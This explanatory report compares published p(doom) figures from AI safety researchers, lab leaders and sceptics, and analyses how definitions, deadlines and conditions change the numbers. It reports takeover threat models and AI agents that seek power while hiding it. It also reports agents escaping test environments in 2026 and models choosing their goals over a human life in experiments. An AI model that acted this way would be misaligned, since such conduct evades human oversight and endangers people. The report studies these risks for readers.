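# P(doom) Figures Compared: Safety Researchers, AI Lab Leaders and Accelerationists

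## What p(doom) means and who the three camps are

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of an event X. AI researchers, company executives, investors, journalists and at least one former head of a US regulator have given such figures, often in interviews, podcasts and social media posts. The figures listed in Grey and Segerie (2025), *The AI Risk Spectrum*, range from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

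A p(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly someone believes something and can't be checked against a count of past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts it with an estimate by John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat Graunt's calculation. No such records exist for AI, and Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method either. Each person judges for themselves how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope. Two people may therefore give different numbers because they disagree about the world or only because they are answering different questions, and any comparison has to separate these two causes.

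### From a forum comment to the dictionary

The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, probability and AI whose regulars call themselves rationalists. Tyler thought people had consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that attention-seeking was one reason. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century* and got people to listen. Tyler used "doom" more broadly than people do now, to mean the end of the world from any cause.

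The record after that is patchy. Tyler used the term again in 2010 to mock organisations that raise money by warning of doom. LessWrong readers who later searched for it found no further uses until late 2021, when the safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Shah may have picked it up from others or coined it independently. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, relying on a 2023 New York Times article, credits the term to a Boston programmer (evidently Tyler) in 2009 and says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, then popularised it. Cosmos Institute describes the term as an inside joke among rationalists.

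In 2023, p(doom) spread beyond the forum where it had been a joke. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn publicly of the dangers. Interviewers started asking AI researchers for their p(doom). The term came into general use in September 2026, after a resignation and a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic drew an enormous audience on X. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how an esoteric debate became a gut-level question for lawmakers and investors. By October the economist and columnist Tim Harford was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), and in November Collins Dictionary listed it among the year's notable new words, according to KSL's *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026).

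Oxford University Press shortlisted a related word, "doomerism", for its 2026 word of the year. It defines the word as extreme pessimism, especially the view that catastrophe is inevitable and impossible to prevent (Hindustan Times, *Oxford's 2026 Word of the Year shortlist features 'slopaganda', 'doomerism'*, 2026). Few people who publish a p(doom) are doomers in that sense, since even a figure of 80% leaves a one-in-five chance of avoiding catastrophe.

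### Four things a figure must specify

Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert predictions was to tie each forecast to something objective and set a deadline. A p(doom) needs both, so the speaker must name an event and a period. They must also say what they assume will happen first, and whether the number already assumes that people will act to prevent the catastrophe.

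Definitions of doom vary considerably. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as human extinction only. The mathematician Timothy Gowers also considers only extinction by AI, and tells readers so, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Collins defines it as the collapse of human civilisation. Grey and Segerie include extinction, collapse and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Many researchers speak of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not people die. The loosest definition is that things will go very badly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of this.

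Human extinction is always an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. The collapse of civilisation isn't always one, because a civilisation can recover. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which humanity eventually recovers, and "existential" for harm from which it never does. Some philosophers would also count a future in which everyone lives comfortably but humanity never achieves most of what it could have as an existential catastrophe, though hardly anyone hearing the word "doom" would picture that.

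Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade", or by about September 2036. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", although the article itself got the period right. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030. The error probably comes from a remark by Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. L'Express wrongly attributed the 10% figure to Coxon himself.

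The slip matters because the same percentage implies a different level of risk under each deadline. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, and only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over ten years. If the risk rises as AI systems become more capable, the distortion is larger. Other speakers use 2100 as their deadline or count from when someone builds a sufficiently powerful system, and many give no deadline.

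**The condition.** A conditional figure is a probability that assumes something happens first, usually that someone builds superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Write D for doom and S for the building of superintelligence. The overall probability is then

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S) + P(not S) × P(D given not S).

If doom can come only through superintelligence, the second half of the sum is zero and the overall figure is P(S) × P(D given S). Someone who sees a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the period, and a 50% chance that it would destroy humanity if built, has a conditional figure of 50% and an overall figure of 10%. A forecast can also depend on more than one condition. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without more robust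 alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, most people could die. Axios quotes both sentences with their conditions, and leaving those out would turn them into an unconditional prediction that Christiano did not make.

A p(doom) figure also depends on whether the speaker assumes people will act to reduce the risk, which speakers often leave unsaid. The developer of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, who goes by the name 15, was unusually clear about it. He put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% because he expects humanity always to find ways to intervene. Someone who shares his view of the technology might say 40%, meaning 40% if everyone carries on as now. That figure is a warning, and it should fall if people heed it. Readers who mistake it for a forecast that already accounts for people's response may think the danger can't be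 reduced.

Some critics conclude that nobody can sensibly give a probability for something their own actions affect. This objection is weak for most people, because nothing they do will noticeably change the probability. It is stronger for the head of an AI company, whose decisions are part of what they are forecasting.

### One person, three numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change a figure. Ana, a researcher, sees a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100. If that happens and people do no more to prevent the danger than they do today, she puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 50%. But she sees a 50% chance that governments and companies will make a serious effort in time, which she thinks would cut the chance of a takeover to 10%. She sees a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Without superintelligence, she sees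 no danger of an AI takeover or of AI killing everyone.

Her chance of takeover given superintelligence is therefore 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. Multiplying by the 60% chance that superintelligence arrives gives 18%, and a third of that is 6%.

| Ana's answer | Event, by 2100 | Condition | Counts on a possible serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | AI takeover | Someone builds superintelligence | No |
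| 18% | AI takeover | None | Yes |
| 6% | Human extinction | None | Yes |

Ana could truthfully tell a podcast host 50%, a parliamentary committee 18% and a newspaper 6%. If asked only about the next ten years, she would give a fourth, even lower number.

The highest of the three is more than eight times the lowest, even though the underlying beliefs are the same. So when one public figure says 6% and another says 50%, it is quite possible that they agree. Definitions can also account for some of the gap between 0.01% and 95%, but it's hard to see how two people with similar beliefs, asked about roughly the same event and period, could end up that far apart.

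### Alignment, e/acc and d/acc

Much of the worry behind the higher figures concerns superintelligence, which does not exist yet, rather than current systems. Hubinger said after his post that the risk from today's models remains low, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. This is expected to get harder as systems become more capable, because people may no longer understand or predict what the systems are doing. Grey and Segerie distinguish misalignment, where a system pursues the wrong goals despite its makers' good intentions, from misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Some people include a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI's help in their p(doom), while others count only catastrophes caused by misaligned systems.

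Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that formed on Twitter in 2022. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, posted under the name Beff Jezos. Supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and they think attempts to slow it are themselves dangerous. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety research.

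Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in 2023 as an alternative. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive". Buterin favours speeding up technologies that protect people, such as defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, so they stay ahead of technologies that make attacks easier.

### Who belongs to which camp

Safety researchers work mainly on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, whether at a university, a non-profit, a government institute or an AI company. Lab leaders are the founders and chief executives of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Accelerationists publicly argue that AI development should go faster, or that the risk of catastrophe is no reason to slow it.

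This report groups people by the role they held on the day they made the statement. Grouping them by how worried they sound would make the comparison circular, because the worried camp would have high numbers by definition. Some circularity remains, since accelerationists are identified by their public position on how fast AI should be developed, and people who think the risk is tiny have less reason to want a slowdown. Still, a person's position on speed doesn't determine their probability estimate.

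Buterin is the clearest case of that. He belongs with the accelerationists because he proposed a variant of accelerationism, yet Grey and Segerie list him at 10%, the bottom of the range they give for Hinton. Some of Elon Musk's warnings resemble those of safety researchers, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems. But he announced his own lab, xAI, a few months later, and he counts as a lab leader because he founded it and co-founded OpenAI.

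Safety researchers employed by AI labs are the largest group that could fit more than one camp. Jan Leike worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, where Hubinger also works. Both count as safety researchers because neither runs the company, and Financial Express notes that Hubinger gave his figure as a personal view, not as Anthropic's. Their employer may still influence what they say, in either direction, and the rule can't correct for that. Each figure is classified by the person's role when they published it. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, but his 2023 figures still count as a safety researcher's because he ran a non-profit research centre at the time.

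Yann LeCun fits none of the camps. When he put the risk below 0.01%, he was Meta's chief AI scientist, not its founder or chief executive. He opposes slowing AI research out of fear of extinction, so he often sides with the accelerationists on policy. But he argues that the danger is not real and has not endorsed speed for its own sake, so "sceptic" describes him better. The journalists, the statistician Nate Silver and the former US competition regulator Lina Khan, who have all given their own figures, are also outside the camps.

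## Safety researchers' figures, from Christiano to Yudkowsky

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who was then running the Alignment Research Center, wrote a short post called "My views on 'doom'". People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and he wanted to answer several versions of the question in one place. Few people have specified a personal estimate as carefully. He gave three totals and their parts, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces with charts:

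- An AI takeover: 22%. This is a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, plus a 7% chance that those systems don't but go on to build smarter ones that do.
- Most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI: 20%. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, for 9.
- Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years: 46%. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and another 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or a society that drives itself crazy.

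By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The totals overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. Sorting the same numbers into futures that exclude one another makes the overlap easier to see:

| Future | Chance | AI takeover? | Most humans die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% | Yes | No |
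| War, terrorism or the like kills most people | 9% | No | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | No | No |
| None of these | 54% | No | No |

The four bad futures add up to 46%, although the probability of takeover is only 22% and that of mass death 20%. This split assumes that every takeover happens within the ten years, since Christiano told a reader that almost all of the risk falls there. He therefore gave humanity a nearly even chance of ruining its future, but an 80% chance that most people would still be alive a decade after powerful AI arrived. Most people survive in more than half of his irreversibly bad futures. He thought survival likely mainly because an AI that took over might care about humans a little.

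People often repeat Christiano's 20% as a chance of extinction, but he told readers that he meant more than half of humanity dying, which includes outcomes short of extinction. The remaining 54% also includes some bad futures. One reader of the charts pointed out that a thousand-year dictatorship kept in power by AI would be bad but not irreversible.

These forecasts assume that people will try to prevent the danger. If nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, Christiano thought his 15% figure for takeover by human-built AI systems would rise to about 50%, and that takeover would become 80–90% likely if the neglect went on indefinitely. But he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario. He also told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said only the 15% had much to do with his day job.

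Public reports of Christiano's views are much less tidy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), published a month before the post, put him at 10–20%, probably for something close to takeover. Futurism reported that he spoke on a podcast of "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Both figures are compatible with the table.

### Christiano's new number

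In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also sit on its Safety and Security Committee and be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios quoted his conditional warnings about superintelligence, but he also gave unconditional estimates in a note to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. All things considered, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He appears to mean the risk he described in the main text, a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" after a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities.

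These two numbers imply that he expects the danger to grow. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so reaching 15% requires nearly 6% in each of the last two years. They also suggest that he has become more pessimistic since 2023. Loss of control is close to what he then called takeover, which he put at 22% with no deadline. He now puts loss of control at 15% by about September 2029. He may think the total risk has risen, or only that the outcome will become clear sooner. It's impossible to tell which without a long-run figure.

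Christiano's reasoning starts from AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have these within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take several months to several years. These systems would then build better ones, and he thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

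The danger arises because developers train AI agents by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, and an agent that learns to pursue reward, or something correlated with it, may have reason to seek power and hide what it is doing. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this is more than theoretical. Readers on LessWrong remarked that he had softened his tone because he was now a director, though one still found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

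### Leike's and Karnofsky's ranges

Jan Leike's 10–90% range came from an interviewer. In 2023, when Leike was at OpenAI, the interviewer told him that he hadn't tried to pin down his own p(doom) but supposed it was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike answered that he would probably give the same range. The exchange appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither speaker defined doom there or set a deadline.

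Leike's range runs from odds of doom of 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1, a factor of 81. It reveals very little about what he expects to happen, and taking the midpoint would give him a 50% that he never stated. But it is incompatible with either dismissing the danger or thinking catastrophe is nearly certain.

In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote about the odds of AI takeover if someone builds transformative AI very soon, in a world much like the present one. He said he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put those odds under 10% or over 90%. He was describing which answers he found unreasonable, but lists of p(doom) figures present 10% to 90% as his own range. Astral Codex Ten gives him 50% on what it calls "a somewhat related question".

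Karnofsky has reasons to distrust both extremes. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that we should expect disaster if AI systems are powerful enough to defeat humans and aim for states of the world that nobody intended. He adds that the warning signs may be ambiguous, as they are before a coup, because the plotters hide their plans. Yet in *Success without dignity* he tells a story in which people still avoid catastrophe. They align AI systems of roughly human level, which change the world so much that almost any outcome becomes possible.

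### The Coxon resignation and Hubinger's "over 10%"

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that executives and senior researchers privately admit fears that they tone down for the press. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. He gave no probability. He was more hopeful than the headlines suggested, since he thought the US labs could agree to pace their work, though preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

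CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger backed him within a day. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, without conditions. He explained that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He said he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

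"Over 10%" is a lower bound, so it could describe an estimate of 11% or 60%. It also refers to the most extreme event on the list, since a catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors wouldn't count. Christiano's recent numbers may be close to it. If he still thinks, as he did in 2023, that about half of takeovers would kill most people, his 15% over three years implies a 7–8% chance of a takeover that kills most people by 2029. He hasn't made this rough conversion himself, and "most people" is still not everyone.

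Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and many people called Hubinger's reply either a blunder or fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, but the marketing theory fits poorly with the timing, since Hubinger was endorsing a colleague who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives. Axios offers a better explanation for the uproar, which is that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it like a 10% chance of a plane crash.

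### Figures from 50% to near certainty

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026. The figure reflects his own uncertainty and is conditional on someone creating superintelligence, so his overall p(doom) may well be lower.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then working at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that "AI doom is 70% likely". He gave no deadline, but said that people who put doom below about 20% were being "very unreasonable". He later left OpenAI to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 he gave a figure of 70–80%, around the time the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become too advanced for people to check what goals they have.

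Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. He didn't specify what event or period the figure covered, or say what had changed his mind. Going from 20% to 80% means going from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 4 to 1, so whatever he learned in those two years should have been at least sixteen times as likely in a world heading for doom as in a safe one. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that time, which may have contributed to the change.

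The figure usually given for Yudkowsky, over 95%, seems to be an interpretation of his views more than a quotation. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2023 that he "seems to think" it is over 90%. The reporter who profiled him in DT Next's *DoomsdAI* recalls being told that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Hinton has apparently attributed "99.999" percent to Yudkowsky, but the website for Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies this and says five nines would be "an insane degree of confidence". As the book's title suggests, Yudkowsky's near certainty is conditional on someone building superintelligence with anything like current methods, which he campaigns to prevent.

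He argues that developers can only train an AI in situations where its mistakes are survivable, because if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct it. So good behaviour has to carry over, untested, from harmless situations to ones where the system is much more intelligent and could overpower humanity. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay that disputes the conclusion, describes the problem similarly, saying that nobody can predict what such a system will do once it has options it never had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to want something other than human welfare, though not necessarily to hate anyone. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

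Even if each step is plausible, a 95% estimate requires confidence that no safeguard will work and that the argument has no errors. Some critics think Yudkowsky's record should make people wary of relying on his confidence. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that being very sure of sudden AI progress would have been unreasonable in the early 2000s, because the arguments for it had significant gaps.

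Roman Yampolskiy is even more certain. He has put the chance of doom at 99.9% within a hundred years, and at other times as high as 99.999999%. His main reason is that he thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system indefinitely, and a single failure would be enough. The higher figure leaves humanity one chance in 100 million, a thousandth of the chance left by 99.999%, which Yudkowsky's website calls insane. It is hard to imagine what evidence about an unbuilt technology could justify such a figure.

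### Yudkowsky's objection to the question

Yudkowsky wishes people would stop asking for p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that he spent two decades telling people not to swap made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and that they then started swapping p(doom) instead. He argues that a useful probability has to depend on what people do, and that two people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of the world. He also thinks that forcing a vague intuition into a percentage can damage the intuition, and that most people lack the training to do it meaningfully. In practice, he says, the number works like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

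The book's website also objects that a high p(doom) can reflect a belief that the world can't prevent catastrophe or a belief that it can but won't. If most people mean the second but everyone assumes the first, the figures could discourage the efforts that would prevent catastrophe.

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that he had brought this on himself with "Death with Dignity", a 2022 post that discussed humanity's chances in log-odds, a scale for comparing very small and very large probabilities. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number. Others thought his replacement question was worse, and asked whose policy he meant and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, to 1% or to nothing. One commenter compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years.

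The most direct reply was that anyone who works on preventing AI takeover needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is, and that it is odd for someone as opinionated as Yudkowsky to object to giving one. Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. But Neel Nanda, another safety researcher, refuses to give a p(doom) because he isn't confident in his answer and thinks that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

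Yudkowsky is right that a single percentage hides what people are expected to do about the danger, but that is a reason to ask for more than one number. Christiano gave 15% for takeover by human-built systems and about 50% if nobody tries to prevent it, and the gap shows how much he thinks prevention efforts reduce the risk. Yudkowsky's concern that identical numbers can hide different models is harder to address, because no list of percentages can show why people believe them.

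### How far apart safety researchers are

The named figures run from Hubinger's "over 10%" to Yampolskiy's near certainty. But in March 2023 Astral Codex Ten listed a lower figure, 2%, for Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that year that her own chance of dying from AI before 2100 was about 20%.

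Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying within ten years, while Christiano's 46% includes futures in which nobody dies but humanity permanently loses its prospects. Irving and Yudkowsky are easier to compare because both assume that someone builds superintelligence. In odds, Irving's 50% is 1 to 1 and Yudkowsky's 95% is 19 to 1. Different definitions of doom could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it, because Yudkowsky means human extinction and a looser definition would only raise his figure.

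Safety researchers also find one another's numbers unreasonable. Kokotajlo calls anyone below about 20% unreasonable, which would include Aaronson at 2%. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone above 90%, at least if powerful AI came soon, and that would include Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. Christiano's 46%, Irving's 50% and Kokotajlo's own 70–80% fall between those limits.

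## The figures of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton has put the risk of existential catastrophe above 50% and Bengio has said about 20%, while lists of p(doom) figures put LeCun's below 0.01%. Hinton's figure is at least 5,000 times LeCun's, and Bengio's is at least 2,000 times LeCun's. Different definitions of doom explain little of this gap. If only one in ten of the catastrophes Bengio has in mind killed everyone, his estimate for extinction would be 2%, which is still at least 200 times LeCun's figure.

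### Hinton's two numbers

In June 2024 Hinton answered questions at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. He said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He arrived at 10–20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

The higher number is his independent impression, the estimate he reaches from his own reading of the evidence. The lower one is his all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for what other informed people believe. A person can sincerely hold both, because when people who know as much as you do disagree with you, you may be the one who is mistaken.

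The simplest way to make the adjustment is a weighted average. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Hinton's own view is 55%, the people he knows average 5%, and he gives his own view a fifth of the weight. His adjusted figure is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%. The real adjustment must also be large, because to get from over 50% to 20% this way, he has to give his own view less than two-fifths of the weight, even if everyone else's estimate is zero.

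Hinton's best guess is 10–20%, but his figure above 50% is better for averaging many experts' opinions. The lower figure already includes other people's doubts, so the average would count them twice. Most lists and news reports give only one of the two. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" without his adjustment for those doubts, and newspapers usually print 10–20% without the higher figure he adjusted.

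His later statements vary in what they cover:

| Date | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Over 50% (own view) | Existential catastrophe | Not stated |
| June 2024 | 10–20% (allowing for others) | Existential catastrophe | Not stated |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| September 2026, to the BBC | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
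| September 2026, to NDTV | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | Not stated |

The Greek newspaper Eleftheros Typos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* recounts the BBC radio exchange about Hinton's December 2024 figure. Asked whether his estimate had changed, Hinton said not particularly. He agreed that the odds were, if anything, going up only after the host, former finance minister Sajid Javid, remarked that they seemed to be. Newspapers nevertheless reported the figure as Hinton shortening the odds.

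Hinton made the 2026 BBC remark a day after Evan Hubinger's post, when the presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked whether he, too, put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as saying that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. He accepted someone else's number as reasonable, which is weaker than offering his own, and he didn't say whether his answer took other people's views into account.

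Even so, the remark suggests that he thinks the danger is closer than he did in 2024. If the risk were the same every year, 10–20% over 30 years would come to only about 3.5–7% over ten. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he said in the same interview that his time window had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20, and then to ten or perhaps fewer.

Hinton doesn't claim much precision for his estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he also called the 10–20% he gave NDTV more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

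### How Bengio got to about 20%

In July 2023 Bengio told Australia's ABC News that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Unusually, he also explained some of his reasoning. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

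Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so Bengio either rounded down to 20%, which the words "around, like" allow, or used at least one more factor. The ABC described the two as among several inputs. Another likely input is the chance that such an attack succeeds, since someone could turn AI against humanity at scale and still fail to cause a catastrophe. If Bengio put the second input at 60%, the product would be 30%, and a two-thirds chance of success would bring it down to 20%.

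Bengio's figure includes deliberate misuse by people, which many estimates of AI takeover leave out. It covers only human-level AI that arrives by about 2033, although he set no deadline for the catastrophe. He saw an even chance that the technology would arrive by then, so his figure implies about a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does.

Bengio was willing to revise his estimate. He said he had spent weeks asking people to convince him that he shouldn't worry, because he would be much happier if they did, but nobody had.

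Bengio does not seem to have published a new percentage since, and his later statements have been both more and less optimistic. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026) that his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". He now directs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI systems safe enough to keep dangerous ones in check. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to understand and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Critics doubt that the approach would work, and think it may arrive too late because the leading companies' models are improving so quickly.

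By September Bengio sounded alarmed again. AI agents had escaped from companies' test environments that summer, and Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat* reports that he told CTV News this showed developers were now building AI systems with "their own goals". He still thought people could put safeguards in place in time. His most recent interview, in November, appeared on CBS News under the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

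These statements are compatible, since Bengio can be more hopeful that a technical solution exists and more worried that companies won't wait for it. But the timeline behind his 2023 figure looks out of date. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a TED talk in which he said that AI once expected in decades or centuries "might be just in a few years". If he now saw an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2033 and kept his other estimates the same, his total would rise from 20% to 32%. Optimism about LawZero's research would lower it, but he hasn't said by how much.

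### LeCun's "below 0.01%"

LeCun's number, 0.01% or 1 in 10,000, is harder to trace to his own words. Lists usually cite an April 2024 TechRadar article about another researcher's warnings, and add that LeCun thinks AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Taken literally, that comparison implies a risk more than sixty times lower than 0.01%. The last asteroid to cause a mass extinction hit Earth 66 million years ago, and one such impact every 66 million years would be a risk of about 1 in 660,000 per century.

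In September 2026 Axios quoted LeCun making a different comparison. He said that any guess is a wild one, but that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim, because someone who put the chance of nuclear holocaust at 1% could agree with it and still put doom from AI at 0.1%, ten times the ceiling that the lists give for LeCun.

LeCun shows little sign of having become more worried. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline slightly misplaces "zero concerns", which LeCun uses in the article about the recent incidents with AI agents. Neither phrase is a probability, so "below 0.01%" is best read as shorthand for "not worth worrying about".

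One of his reasons is that intelligence doesn't come with a desire for power or self-preservation. In his view, people have these drives because they evolved, and engineers need not build them into machines. In 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. He also thinks current systems are not very capable, and told the Wall Street Journal that AI is dumber than a cat, according to PC Gamer.

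LeCun's doubts about current systems can't by themselves support a figure below 0.01%. They are a reason to expect human-level AI to come later or from a different design, but not to expect it to be safe. He believes he knows in outline how to build it with another design. If he saw even a 50% chance that someone eventually succeeds, he would have to put the chance of catastrophe after that below 1 in 5,000 to keep his overall figure that low.

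LeCun's figure therefore depends mostly on his confidence that people can keep such systems obedient. *Munk AI debate*, an essay by a critic of his, calls this probably the biggest source of their disagreement. LeCun thinks he knows roughly how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient, while the critic thinks LeCun's design would produce one that pursues its own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". LeCun's second argument, quoted by TechSpot, is that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". This assumes that developers would notice the danger in time and that all of them would then stop.

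### What Hinton and Bengio reply

Hinton grants that AI has no inborn drives, but MIT Sloan reports that he worries people will let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a task. More control helps with almost any task, so a system could seek power without an instinct for it. Bengio similarly told the Wall Street Journal that building machines much smarter than us with preservation goals of their own would be "like creating a competitor to humanity", according to Fortune. He added that in some recent experiments, AI models forced to choose between their assigned goals and a human life might choose the goals.

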